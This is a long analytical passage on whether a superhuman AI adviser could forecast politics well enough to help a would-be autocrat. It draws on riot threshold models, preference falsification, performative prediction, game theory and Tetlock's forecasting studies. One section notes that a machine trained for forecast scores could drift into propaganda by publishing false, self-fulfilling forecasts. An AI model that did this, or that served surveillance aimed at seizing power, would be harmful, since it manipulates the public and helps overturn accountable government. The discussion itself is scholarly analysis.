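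A strategist could have discovered the flaw in the ballot before the election. If someone had tested it on a thousand Democrats, eight or nine would probably have voted for Buchanan by mistake. No poll could have detected the final margin, which was less than one vote in ten thousand. But a strategist who knew only that Florida would be close had reason enough to check the ballots in every county, and that check could have won Gore the presidency even though his campaign could not forecast the winner. This counts against the third premise of the ceiling argument, that advantage depends on foreseeing distant outcomes.

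### Running the same market eight times

Sociologists can rerun a small market, which historians can't do with an election. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website offering 48 songs by unknown bands. It attracted 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, and every song began with no downloads in each.

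Different songs became hits in different worlds. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular ones less popular, than among people who couldn't see the download counts. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The gap between popular and unpopular songs grew, and so did the differences between worlds. The experimenters judged a song's quality by how well it did among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

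Salganik and colleagues infer that predictability has limits "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". Their finding is the most direct support for the first premise in this section, because better knowledge of the songs or the listeners could not have removed the uncertainty about how the worlds would differ, at least for someone forecasting before the first download.

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) ran a political version of the experiment in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether robots should replace lawyers. In eight of ten separate groups, participants could see which party had so far been more inclined to agree. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more favourable in one group was less favourable in another. Positions that seem to follow naturally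 from a party's beliefs may therefore depend a lot on who gave an opinion first.

But the partisan split among the first ten people to answer in a world was a good predictor of the split among the rest, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The split among people who had answered without seeing others' views had a correlation of only 0.18. A forecaster who arrived slightly late could thus do much better than even a brilliant one who arrived before the start. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled views, so the result doesn't extend to issues like abortion, on which both parties took sides long ago.

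If early movers matter so much, somebody may be able to supply them. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true popularity in the displayed counts. For most songs the false popularity then became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered. A government that controls counts like these, or the evening news, can try to make its preferred opinion catch on instead of guessing which one will.

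### A crowd of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how nearly identical groups can behave very differently. In its example, a hundred people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone by breaking a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred are rioting.

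If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break his window, but nobody would join him, and the riot would end with one rioter. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than x, and r(t) the share rioting at step t. Then

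r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The jump doesn't require such an artificial spread of thresholds. Granovetter also considered a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread increases, the number of rioters creeps up to about six. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number leaps to nearly a hundred, while the average threshold stays where it was. An adviser who knew the average attitude perfectly would still be badly wrong about the outcome if he had the spread slightly wrong.

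Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose each threshold from 0% to 99% belongs to 1% of the people in a large city, and a hundred of them gather at random. In 37% of such gatherings, nobody has a threshold of 0%, so nothing happens. In another 14%, exactly one person has a threshold of 0% and nobody has a threshold of 1%, so one person riots and nobody joins. Over half of the crowds therefore produce no more than one rioter, even though the city as a whole seems ready to riot.

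Some crowds are less sensitive to small changes. When Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth simulated crowds in which people pay more attention to their friends than to strangers, the full riot usually shrank to a single rioter, but the crowd that had stopped at one rarely got beyond five or ten. Whether small changes matter depends on the distribution of thresholds, which nobody can tell by looking at the crowd.

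### Why revolutions surprise people

The economist Timur Kuran based his account of revolutions on this ignorance. *Now Out of Never* (1991), about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people living under a dictatorship practise "preference falsification", professing support for a government they dislike because honesty is dangerous. Each person will speak honestly once the crowd in the street is large enough to make it worth the risk. Since people hide their opinions, neither the government nor the opposition knows how many citizens are close to doing so. The citizens don't know either, so each may think he is almost alone.

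A regime can look secure until a minor incident brings out a few people, whose example brings out more. Once it has fallen, those who had praised it have good reason to claim that they always hated it, and historians find plenty of evidence that discontent was universal. The revolution then looks inevitable even to people who never expected it. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened. Only 5% said that a year earlier they had expected such a revolution, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The share who were surprised was probably higher, since people tend to remember having known things all along.

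Kuran concluded that revolutions would go on surprising people. Part of that uncertainty looks reducible by a machine that can read everybody's messages, because people complain to their friends about governments that they praise in public. East Germany's secret police had one of the densest networks of informers ever built, and the government was still taken by surprise, but informers write reports faster than anyone can read them, and a machine would not have that problem. On the other hand, people who know that the government reads their messages hide their views there too. Most people have also probably never considered their threshold, meaning how many others would have to be in the square before they went too, and couldn't report it accurately if asked.

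A ruler's adviser might therefore learn who is unhappy long before it could learn what they will do about it. Plotters and protest leaders also can't be sure what unhappy people will do, and they have fewer informers than the ruler.

### Several routes to the same outcome

A counterargument is that the particular trigger seldom matters because another would have had the same effect. If Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo, Europe's armies and alliances would still have been in place, and the next crisis could have started the war. But that crisis might also have ended peacefully, as several earlier ones had.

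Expert opinion is a poor way to settle such disputes, as Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked specialists how likely events such as the Cuban missile crisis had been to end differently. Specialists who believed in general laws of politics tended to reject scenarios in which a small change contradicted a law they favoured. When they accepted that the small event might have gone otherwise, they often argued that history would soon have returned to the same course.

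Tetlock and Lebow then had specialists break the alternative outcomes down into detailed scenarios and judge each one. The specialists now rated the alternatives as more likely, and the probabilities they gave the parts added up to more than the probability they gave the whole. It is as if someone gave a wider war over Cuba a 20% chance, but gave 10% each to four different ways it could have started. The people most open to alternatives were the most prone to this mistake. A person's confidence is therefore weak evidence of how contingent an outcome was, since people who think in laws will underrate contingency and people who enjoy imagining might-have-beens will overrate it.

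Repetition provides a stronger argument for the opposing case. Granovetter supposes that every crowd in a city has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. If one crowd gathers in a year, there will probably be no riot. If ten gather, the chance of no riot is 0.9^10, or 35%, and with fifty it is about 0.5%. Each riot still depends on who happened to be in the square, but anyone could forecast that the larger city will have one. He suggests that this helps explain why the number of riots in American cities in the 1960s depended mainly on the size of the Black population and hardly at all on other local conditions. Similarly, a leader who wants a pretext for emergency powers does not need to foresee any particular crisis, as long as some crisis occurs every year.

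Large numbers may also make a single crowd easier to predict. In Granovetter's model people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people be slightly erratic, so that a person sometimes joins too early or drops out. They simulated groups of a hundred at the point where Granovetter's number of rioters suddenly jumps, and found that erratic behavior made the outcome more predictable. With exact thresholds, about a quarter of the groups had a riot of nearly everyone and the rest fizzled out. With erratic people, every group ended up rioting, because someone always joined early where the riot would otherwise have stalled. Groups of a thousand reached that outcome sooner, while groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

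The result comes from a simulation, and "slightly erratic" understates how erratically some of the people in it behave. They make the wrong choice only 3% of the time on average, but those near their thresholds choose almost at random. In Granovetter's crowd that stopped at one rioter, Macy and Evtushenko's formula would give each of the two people with a threshold of 2 a 45% chance of joining him at the next step. Macy and Evtushenko also found conditions in which erratic behaviour makes outcomes less predictable. When too few people are willing to start a riot, erratic behaviour can accidentally set off one that would otherwise certainly have failed. They suggest this may help to explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

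Still, if real crowds are anything like this, the size of the group matters a good deal to a ruler and his adviser. A conspiracy of ten officers can fail because one loses his nerve, and the secret police may well end it by arresting the boldest two. Arresting the boldest two hundred in a city of a million angry people would achieve much less, because others would take their place. To forecast what the city will do, the adviser mostly needs to know how angry people are overall, and people living under a dictatorship have good reason to hide their anger.

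## Forecasts that change events and opponents who adapt

A government that expects a large protest on Saturday may close the metro, and a newspaper that forecasts one may bring out people who would have stayed at home. When a forecast, or an action based on it, changes the event being forecast, the effect is called reflexivity. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) contrasts politics with the weather: carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but governments react to one another's moves. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, concludes that political forecasts will remain less accurate than weather forecasts. That may be so, but reactions spoil a forecast only if the forecaster can't foresee them.

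Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). In the legend, a king abandons his baby son because an oracle has said the boy will kill him, and the son, who grows up without knowing his father, later kills him in a quarrel. The sociologist Robert Merton had already described one form of the effect in 1948 as the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that comes true because people act on it. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

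Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of traffic services, which fill a quiet road by sending drivers to it. The paper traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. If the same were true of politics, nobody could publish an accurate political forecast, even a short-range one.

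### How a published forecast can still be correct

Two papers published in 1954 showed that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for their reaction. Herbert Simon's paper was about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* was about prices.

Suppose a party would get 45% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so the party's vote moves by 0.2 points for each point by which the published forecast differs from 50. If the forecast is f, the result is

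v = 45 + 0.2(f − 50)

A pollster who publishes 45% will be wrong, because the party then gets 44%. Publishing 44% doesn't work either, since the result is then 43.8%. The pollster needs a forecast equal to the result it produces. Setting the result v equal to the forecast f gives 0.8f = 35, so f is 43.75%. If voters had sympathised with the underdog and moved by the same amount in the other direction, the self-consistent forecast would have been about 45.8%.

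In the general proof, R(f) is the result when someone publishes the forecast f, with both measured as shares between 0 and 1. Suppose R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast never makes the result jump. Since a forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 must be exactly right.

Some political reactions change abruptly at a threshold. For example, a president might arrest the plotters whenever a respected institute puts the chance of a coup at 50% or more. If the forecast is below 50%, he does nothing and the true chance is 70%. If it is 50% or more, he makes the arrests and the chance falls to 5%, so the institute can't publish a correct number. Elections are easier to forecast because millions of voters have slightly different thresholds and rarely all react at once.

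The proof also shows only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, the forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe her. For elections this knowledge is poor. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strongly voters drift towards leading or trailing parties. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

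How much this ignorance matters depends on how strongly voters react to the forecast. If the pollster publishes 43.75% and voters favour the underdog, the party gets 46.25%, so she is wrong by only 2.5 points even though she expected the opposite effect. An error of that size could make her name the wrong winner in a close race, but it falls far short of making elections unpredictable.

When people react strongly to forecasts, more than one forecast can be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Among trackers, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" can each be correct if everyone believes it. Officers deciding whether to join a coup are probably mostly trackers, since few want to be on the losing side. Someone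 they all believe can therefore choose which forecast comes true, so reflexivity gives that person power. This is one reason plotters try to seize the radio station.

### Machines that learn from their own effects

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas into machine learning. For example, a bank sets interest rates using a model that predicts who will repay a loan, and those rates affect who repays. Engineers usually deal with such changes by retraining the model on the latest data, but using the retrained model changes people's behaviour again. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining does not change it. The pollster's 43.75% is stable in this sense.

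Retraining converges on a stable model if people don't react too strongly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the condition as εβ/γ < 1. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) changes when the data do, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The pollster's forecasts behave in much the same way, with each one 0.2 times as far from the stable forecast as the one before. Her first was 1.25 points away, her second was 0.25 away and her third would be 0.05 away.

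A self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after its publication has affected events, may not score best. Suppose a government's chance of surviving a crisis is 30% if the published forecast gives it no chance, and rises by half a percentage point for each point added to the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is then 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). A forecaster who announces that survival is certain raises the true chance to 80% and can expect to score 0.20. The announcement is false, but it scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable. A machine trained to get good scores, and able to learn how its forecasts affect events, could therefore drift into propaganda without anybody intending it. According to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, an essay on AI forecasters, training the machine as though its forecasts had no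 influence can produce the self-consistent forecast instead.

### Secret forecasts

An autocrat would keep his adviser's forecasts private. Grunberg and Modigliani treated a private forecast as one that has no effect on events. If nobody outside the autocrat's circle hears a forecast, it can't start a bandwagon among voters or a run on a bank. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of forecasting society are those of private forecasts, meaning the ordinary difficulties of working out what people will do.

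A secret forecast still affects events if the ruler acts on it. Suppose the adviser gives the Third Brigade a 40% chance of mutiny, and the ruler sends the brigade to a distant border, where it stays quiet. Nobody can tell whether the forecast was good. The adviser can partly avoid this problem by making forecasts conditional on the ruler's decision, such as 40% if the brigade stays in the capital and 5% if it goes.

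But the adviser can check only the forecast for the option the ruler chose. If the ruler always moves suspect brigades out of the capital, the adviser gets no evidence about what they would have done there, and it could overestimate the risk of mutiny for years. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason: the data such a model produces never contradict it. The ruler could find out more by leaving a few suspect brigades in place, but he might not want to risk a mutiny.

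Acting on a forecast also reveals it. Officers who see the brigade leave will guess that the ruler distrusts them. If most people hide their opinions, as Kuran argued they do under a dictatorship, the public may learn from a wave of arrests that discontent is widespread. The adviser therefore faces Simon's problem again, except that people are reacting to what the ruler does instead of what a newspaper prints.

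Secrecy lets a ruler publish one forecast and believe another. In the election example, a party that would otherwise get 45% could publish a forecast of 75%, privately expect this to raise its share to 50%, and be right. This works only if voters believe the published number, and after one such election they probably wouldn't. Overall, reflexivity adds little support to the ceiling argument when the forecaster is a government that keeps its forecasts secret and can model the effects of its own actions.

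### Opponents who choose at random

Voters may upset a forecast, but they aren't trying to. An opponent is. Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the opponent plays heads with probability q, the matcher wins with probability

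pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When q is one half, this equals one half for any p. An opponent who tosses a fair coin, and looks at it only when it is time to play, will win half the rounds on average against a child or a superhuman machine. If the opponent plays heads 60% of the time, the matcher can win 60% of the rounds by always playing heads.

A public forecast of such a game has to remain accurate after the players react to it. If someone announced that the opponent would play heads 60% of the time, the matcher would play heads and the opponent would switch to tails. Only a forecast of 50% gives neither player a reason to change. Kakade and Foster (2008) proved a similar general result in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*. When all the players use a suitably calibrated public forecast to choose their moves, the forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies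 in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Randomising protects a player from being outguessed, and it is easy, because any phone can produce random numbers that no adviser could predict. The opposition can therefore neutralise the skill at guessing of the ruler's machine without being as clever as the machine. This part of the ceiling argument is correct when the opponent randomises properly.

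Choosing the right odds is harder than tossing a coin, though. Suppose protesters can march on the television station or the palace, and the ruler has enough police to guard only one. Taking the station is worth 3 to the protesters and the palace 1. If they always march on the station, the ruler guards it and they get nothing. If they toss a fair coin, he still guards the station and they get 0.5 on average. Their best plan is to march on the station only one time in four, which gets them 0.75 on average wherever he sends the police. Few protest leaders would work this out unaided, and they can't calculate it unless they know what each target is worth to both sides. Randomising also has limits, since the protesters would get nothing at any odds if the ruler had enough police for both buildings.

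People are also bad at acting randomly. When they try to make up a random series of heads and tails, they usually switch too often, because long runs look wrong to them. In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine that usually beat people at matching pennies by remembering what they did after winning or losing. Practice helps. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that leading tennis players varied the direction of their serves in roughly the right proportions, but even they switched sides too often. Politicians rarely get that much practice, and they could seldom justify a random decision to their supporters in a crisis.

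Randomising hides a decision only until somebody makes it, and organisations, unlike tennis players, then have to share the decision well before they act. If a movement picks Saturday's target at random on Monday, it has to tell thousands of people where to go, and an informer can report the choice on Tuesday. A ruler with good surveillance can wait for the decision and respond to it without having to predict it. Opponents might do better to choose at the last hour, but then fewer of them would come, or they would come without the things they needed.

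Brenner expects AI systems to compete with one another. If the opposition had one, the system could work out the proper odds, make the random choice and point out habits that the leaders hadn't noticed in themselves. As with Barak and Edelman's "short-term" AI, much depends on whether the ruler can deny his opponents the tools.

### Wars that the parties could not foresee

Opponents may be unpredictable even when nobody is randomising. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that nobody can predict which international crises will become wars. The argument builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 puzzle of why states fight at all. War is costly, so both states would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement they reach after fighting.

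In Gartzke's example, two states both claim $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Both would be better off with any division that gives each at least $31. If one state were stronger, it would get a larger share, but both would still prefer some division to war. Anything both sides can see therefore affects the settlement without causing a war.

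Fearon's most important explanation for war is that states have private information about their strength and their willingness to fight, and reasons to bluff about both. Gartzke adds that the mistakes that lead to war must then be unforeseeable, since a state that could foresee its mistake would have made a different offer. The cause of each war is therefore part of the statistical error term, the part of the outcome that the known facts don't explain. Gartzke compares this to poker, where betting would be pointless if each player always held the same cards, because the others would soon learn what they were.

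In the full version of the example, only state B knows what a war would cost it. State A knows that the cost is somewhere between 0 and C dollars, with every amount equally likely. A demands a share of the $100, and B fights if the demand exceeds $50 plus B's cost of war. Gartzke calculated that war would follow half the time, and inferred that even the best predictions of which crises lead to war would be right about as often as chance. The calculation was wrong because it ignored A's own war costs when choosing A's demand. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected it. A's best demand is 40 + C/2, and the probability of war is

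1/2 − 10/C

If C is $50, A demands $65 and war follows 30% of the time. If war would cost A $40 instead of $20, the chance of war falls to 10%. So even in the model, a forecaster who knows only A's costs can tell more dangerous crises from less dangerous ones. Coletta and Gartzke were more pessimistic, concluding that researchers can seldom measure such costs well enough to say how many wars the model predicts.

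Gartzke concedes that someone with access to the states' private information might be able to predict wars. That matters more for an autocrat's adviser than for a political scientist. With C at $50, A can expect 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 30, or $54.50. If A's adviser could discover B's exact cost, A could demand $50 plus that cost every time, and B would have no reason to fight. A would then get $75 on average, so removing the uncertainty is worth more than a fifth of the prize to A, even in a model built to show that war is unpredictable. Because there would be no wars, the adviser would also have no successful predictions of war as evidence of its skill.

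B would presumably try to stop A from finding out. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* shows that states can gain by keeping each other guessing about their military strength, even though doing so risks war. Better spying would give them more reason to hide things. So the contest itself creates some of the uncertainty in the model, and how much depends on how good each side is at finding things out and concealing them, relative to the other.

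The argument also applies quite well to coups. A president who sees one coming can promote the general or arrest him, so the coups that happen tend to be those he failed to foresee. But Gartzke's conclusion relies on assumptions that look weaker inside a country than between countries.

One assumption is that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, an outsider who knows about it can predict conflicts that they can't. Fearon made this point in a passage that Gartzke quotes. Overconfidence is an obvious candidate. Brenner gives the recent example of President Trump's certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz. A machine that had studied thousands of leaders might recognise such errors fairly reliably, including those of its own employer.

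Gartzke also assumes that few wars come from commitment problems, in which the sides could agree on a settlement today but can't trust each other to keep it tomorrow. He admits he is only asserting this, and notes that commitment problems seem more common in civil wars. They seem likely to be common in seizures of power too. An opposition party that expects the president to control the courts by next year knows his promises will be worthless by then, so it may resist now even if both sides know exactly how strong the other is. An observer could predict that conflict because it arises from a foreseeable change in power, but more information wouldn't prevent it.

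The unpredictability is also narrower than the title suggests. Gartzke expects researchers to do well at identifying states that won't fight, and perhaps at anticipating crises. That would help a ruler decide which neighbours or generals to worry about, even if his adviser couldn't tell him which of them would act.

### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued more broadly in *After Virtue* (1981) that human affairs will always be partly unpredictable. He gave four reasons, aiming to show that managers and officials can't have the scientific expertise they claim. He thought these reasons would also apply to machines, and argued that computers that made decisions and competed as people do couldn't predict one another, even if they fully obeyed deterministic laws.

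MacIntyre's first source of unpredictability is radically new ideas. In an example he borrows from Popper, someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel has to explain what a wheel is, and in doing so invents it. The same limit applies to a superhuman forecaster, since it can't describe an idea it hasn't had. But it might have the idea years before its rivals, and could then predict that they would invent it too. MacIntyre also argues from Alonzo Church's proof that no general procedure can decide, for any given mathematical formula, whether it is provable. He infers that nobody can write a program to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. That doesn't follow, because a program could make good guesses about many theorems without being able to settle them all. In any case, few bids for power have depended on a radically new idea.

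The second source is decisions that people haven't made yet. A person can't predict what he will choose while he is still choosing. An observer might be able to, but he can't predict his own undecided actions, and those may affect the other person's choice. An adviser has this problem whenever its future advice will change events. This is hardly a handicap, because the adviser decides what to advise and can compare what would happen under each option before recommending one. The ruler may ignore the advice, and the adviser would have to forecast that as it would anyone else's behaviour.

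MacIntyre's third source, the game-like character of social life, is the most serious for a would-be autocrat. Each player tries to predict what the others predict about him while hiding his own plans. Several games also go on at once. In MacIntyre's example of a wage negotiation, some of the union's leaders are hoping for jobs with the employers, and a government representative is thinking of running for office in a district full of union members. The players also don't always know which game they are in. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg. A moderately good player can win it for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the real battle. The player knows where the battle will be, how long it will last and which units will arrive, while Lee didn't even know he was about to fight there.

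A superhuman adviser would share some of Lee's ignorance. It couldn't predict a properly randomised choice, and it might not know that a faction had entered the contest until the faction acted. But it wouldn't face this difficulty with opponents who can't hide their plans or vary their habits. MacIntyre suggests that the eventual losers are easier to predict, because success requires deceiving others. If so, the winning side may find politics much easier to predict than an outside observer does.

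The last source of unpredictability is pure accident, as when William III's horse tripped on a molehill, which led to the king's death. No forecaster, however intelligent, could have predicted that. A planner can still prepare for accidents in general by having a successor ready or keeping some troops in reserve.

MacIntyre admits that none of this proves that human affairs must stay unpredictable. He says only that he can make no sense of the idea that a genius might make them fully predictable. He also held that organisations need flexibility to succeed, which Dallas Baptist University's teaching outline *After Virtue, 3rd edition* contrasts with "airtight predictability". From this he inferred that the kind of totalitarian state George Orwell imagined is impossible, because no organisation could make a whole society predictable and still work. But a would-be autocrat needs to predict only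 what a few hundred judges, officers and party officials will do over a few months. Everyone else can remain unpredictable as long as they don't intervene.

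## How far ahead people can forecast political events

Researchers have tested political forecasters most thoroughly on events a few months ahead. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among five university teams. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and beat the others. *Compromising improves forecasting*, a later reanalysis of the project's data, quotes two of the 2011 questions: whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012, and whether a foreign force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before September 2012.

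*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers the first two years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, in which 743 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The organisers randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to work in teams of about 15, and trained some of them in reasoning about probability. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The same people tended to do well on question after question, which would not have happened if good scores were mostly luck.

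Each year the project put its best performers, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Anyone who ranks near the top partly by luck should fall back towards the average the next year. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters went two years in a row without falling back.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, reproduces a chart of accuracy at different ranges from the project's unpublished fourth-year report. The chart measures discrimination by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly as well as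 guesswork. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right.

Muehlhauser thinks these results are at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy beyond the first year. But they are weak evidence for it. Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead, and the far end of the chart includes only questions that stayed open for more than a year, which may have been unusually easy for superforecasters.

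The improvement near the closing date also comes partly from how organisers word such questions. Suppose a country has a 5% risk of a coup every month, and forecasters are asked at the start of January whether there will be one by the end of the year. The chance is 46%, so any forecast is likely to score badly. By the first of December, either the coup has happened or the remaining risk is 5%. Forecasters' scores are now much better, even though they can see no further ahead than they could in January.

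Sotala's comparison against the second premise, that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead beat other participants predicting 100 days ahead, comes from the Good Judgment Project. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* warns that this result might not hold for other kinds of questions, since information about the weather goes out of date in days but information about the climate stays useful for decades.

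### What Expert Political Judgment found

The main evidence on longer ranges comes from Tetlock's earlier project, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists about four countries each, two inside their field and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as the largest party in a legislature losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead and the long-term ones usually three to five.

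In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Gardner, Tetlock reports that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". In the popular version of his result, experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The publisher's description of the book puts the average expert slightly above random guesswork.

Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than that sentence had led him to expect. Specialists' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over the longer range; pure chance would account for none. Their calibration hardly changed, with probabilities off by about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. The specialists did lose their lead over people forecasting outside their own field, whose forecasts accounted for about 14% of the variation at short range and 13%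 at long range.

The experts did slightly better than chance at both ranges, and specialising helped them little. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers keen to expose false expertise exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They also point out that the 2005 results did not directly show whether anyone could forecast beyond five years.

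The correction helps critics of the ceiling argument less than one might expect, because the first premise is about base rates, which are much harder to beat than chance. Tetlock and colleagues confirm that the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and the economy. For changes of leader, which matter most to a coup plotter, the first premise seems roughly right for experts working from public information, and at ranges well short of five years. This doesn't settle how far it holds for better forecasters or for intelligence analysts with secret information.

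### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked for much longer forecasts, though he had little hope that they would be any good. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a slightly different list. They also forecast whether 40 borders would change or secessions succeed. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

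Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, and nine of the 1997 group specialised in borders and secession. Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with the other forecasters and with an imaginary one who always gave the base rate, which was how often the events actually happened over each period. No real person could have known that rate in advance.

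| Subject and range | Base rate only | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists had lower (better) Brier scores than the other forecasters at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

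The border specialists had no advantage, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb is well understood, while nobody knows as much about what makes a province secede.

Some of the growth in errors has nothing to do with foresight. Only 10% of the borders changed within 5 years, but 23% changed within 25, and an event with a 23% chance is harder to score well on than one with a 10% chance. The imaginary forecaster's error on borders therefore nearly doubled, even though she knew the correct base rate throughout. A fairer measure is how much of her error the real forecasters managed to remove. On borders, they removed about a third of it at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25. The nuclear specialists removed about two-thirds at 10 years and were still removing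 half at 25. (The published scores are rounded, so these fractions are rough.)

At 25 years ahead, people were close to the prediction horizon for borders, but the specialists were not obviously near it for nuclear weapons. The first premise is false if it means that nobody can beat base rates on any political question more than a few years ahead.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. All the cases of a country going nuclear came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and left out hopeless questions such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years.

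The scores also reflect only one course of history. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and they scored better on that question because none occurred. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. But their lead on proliferation would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb.

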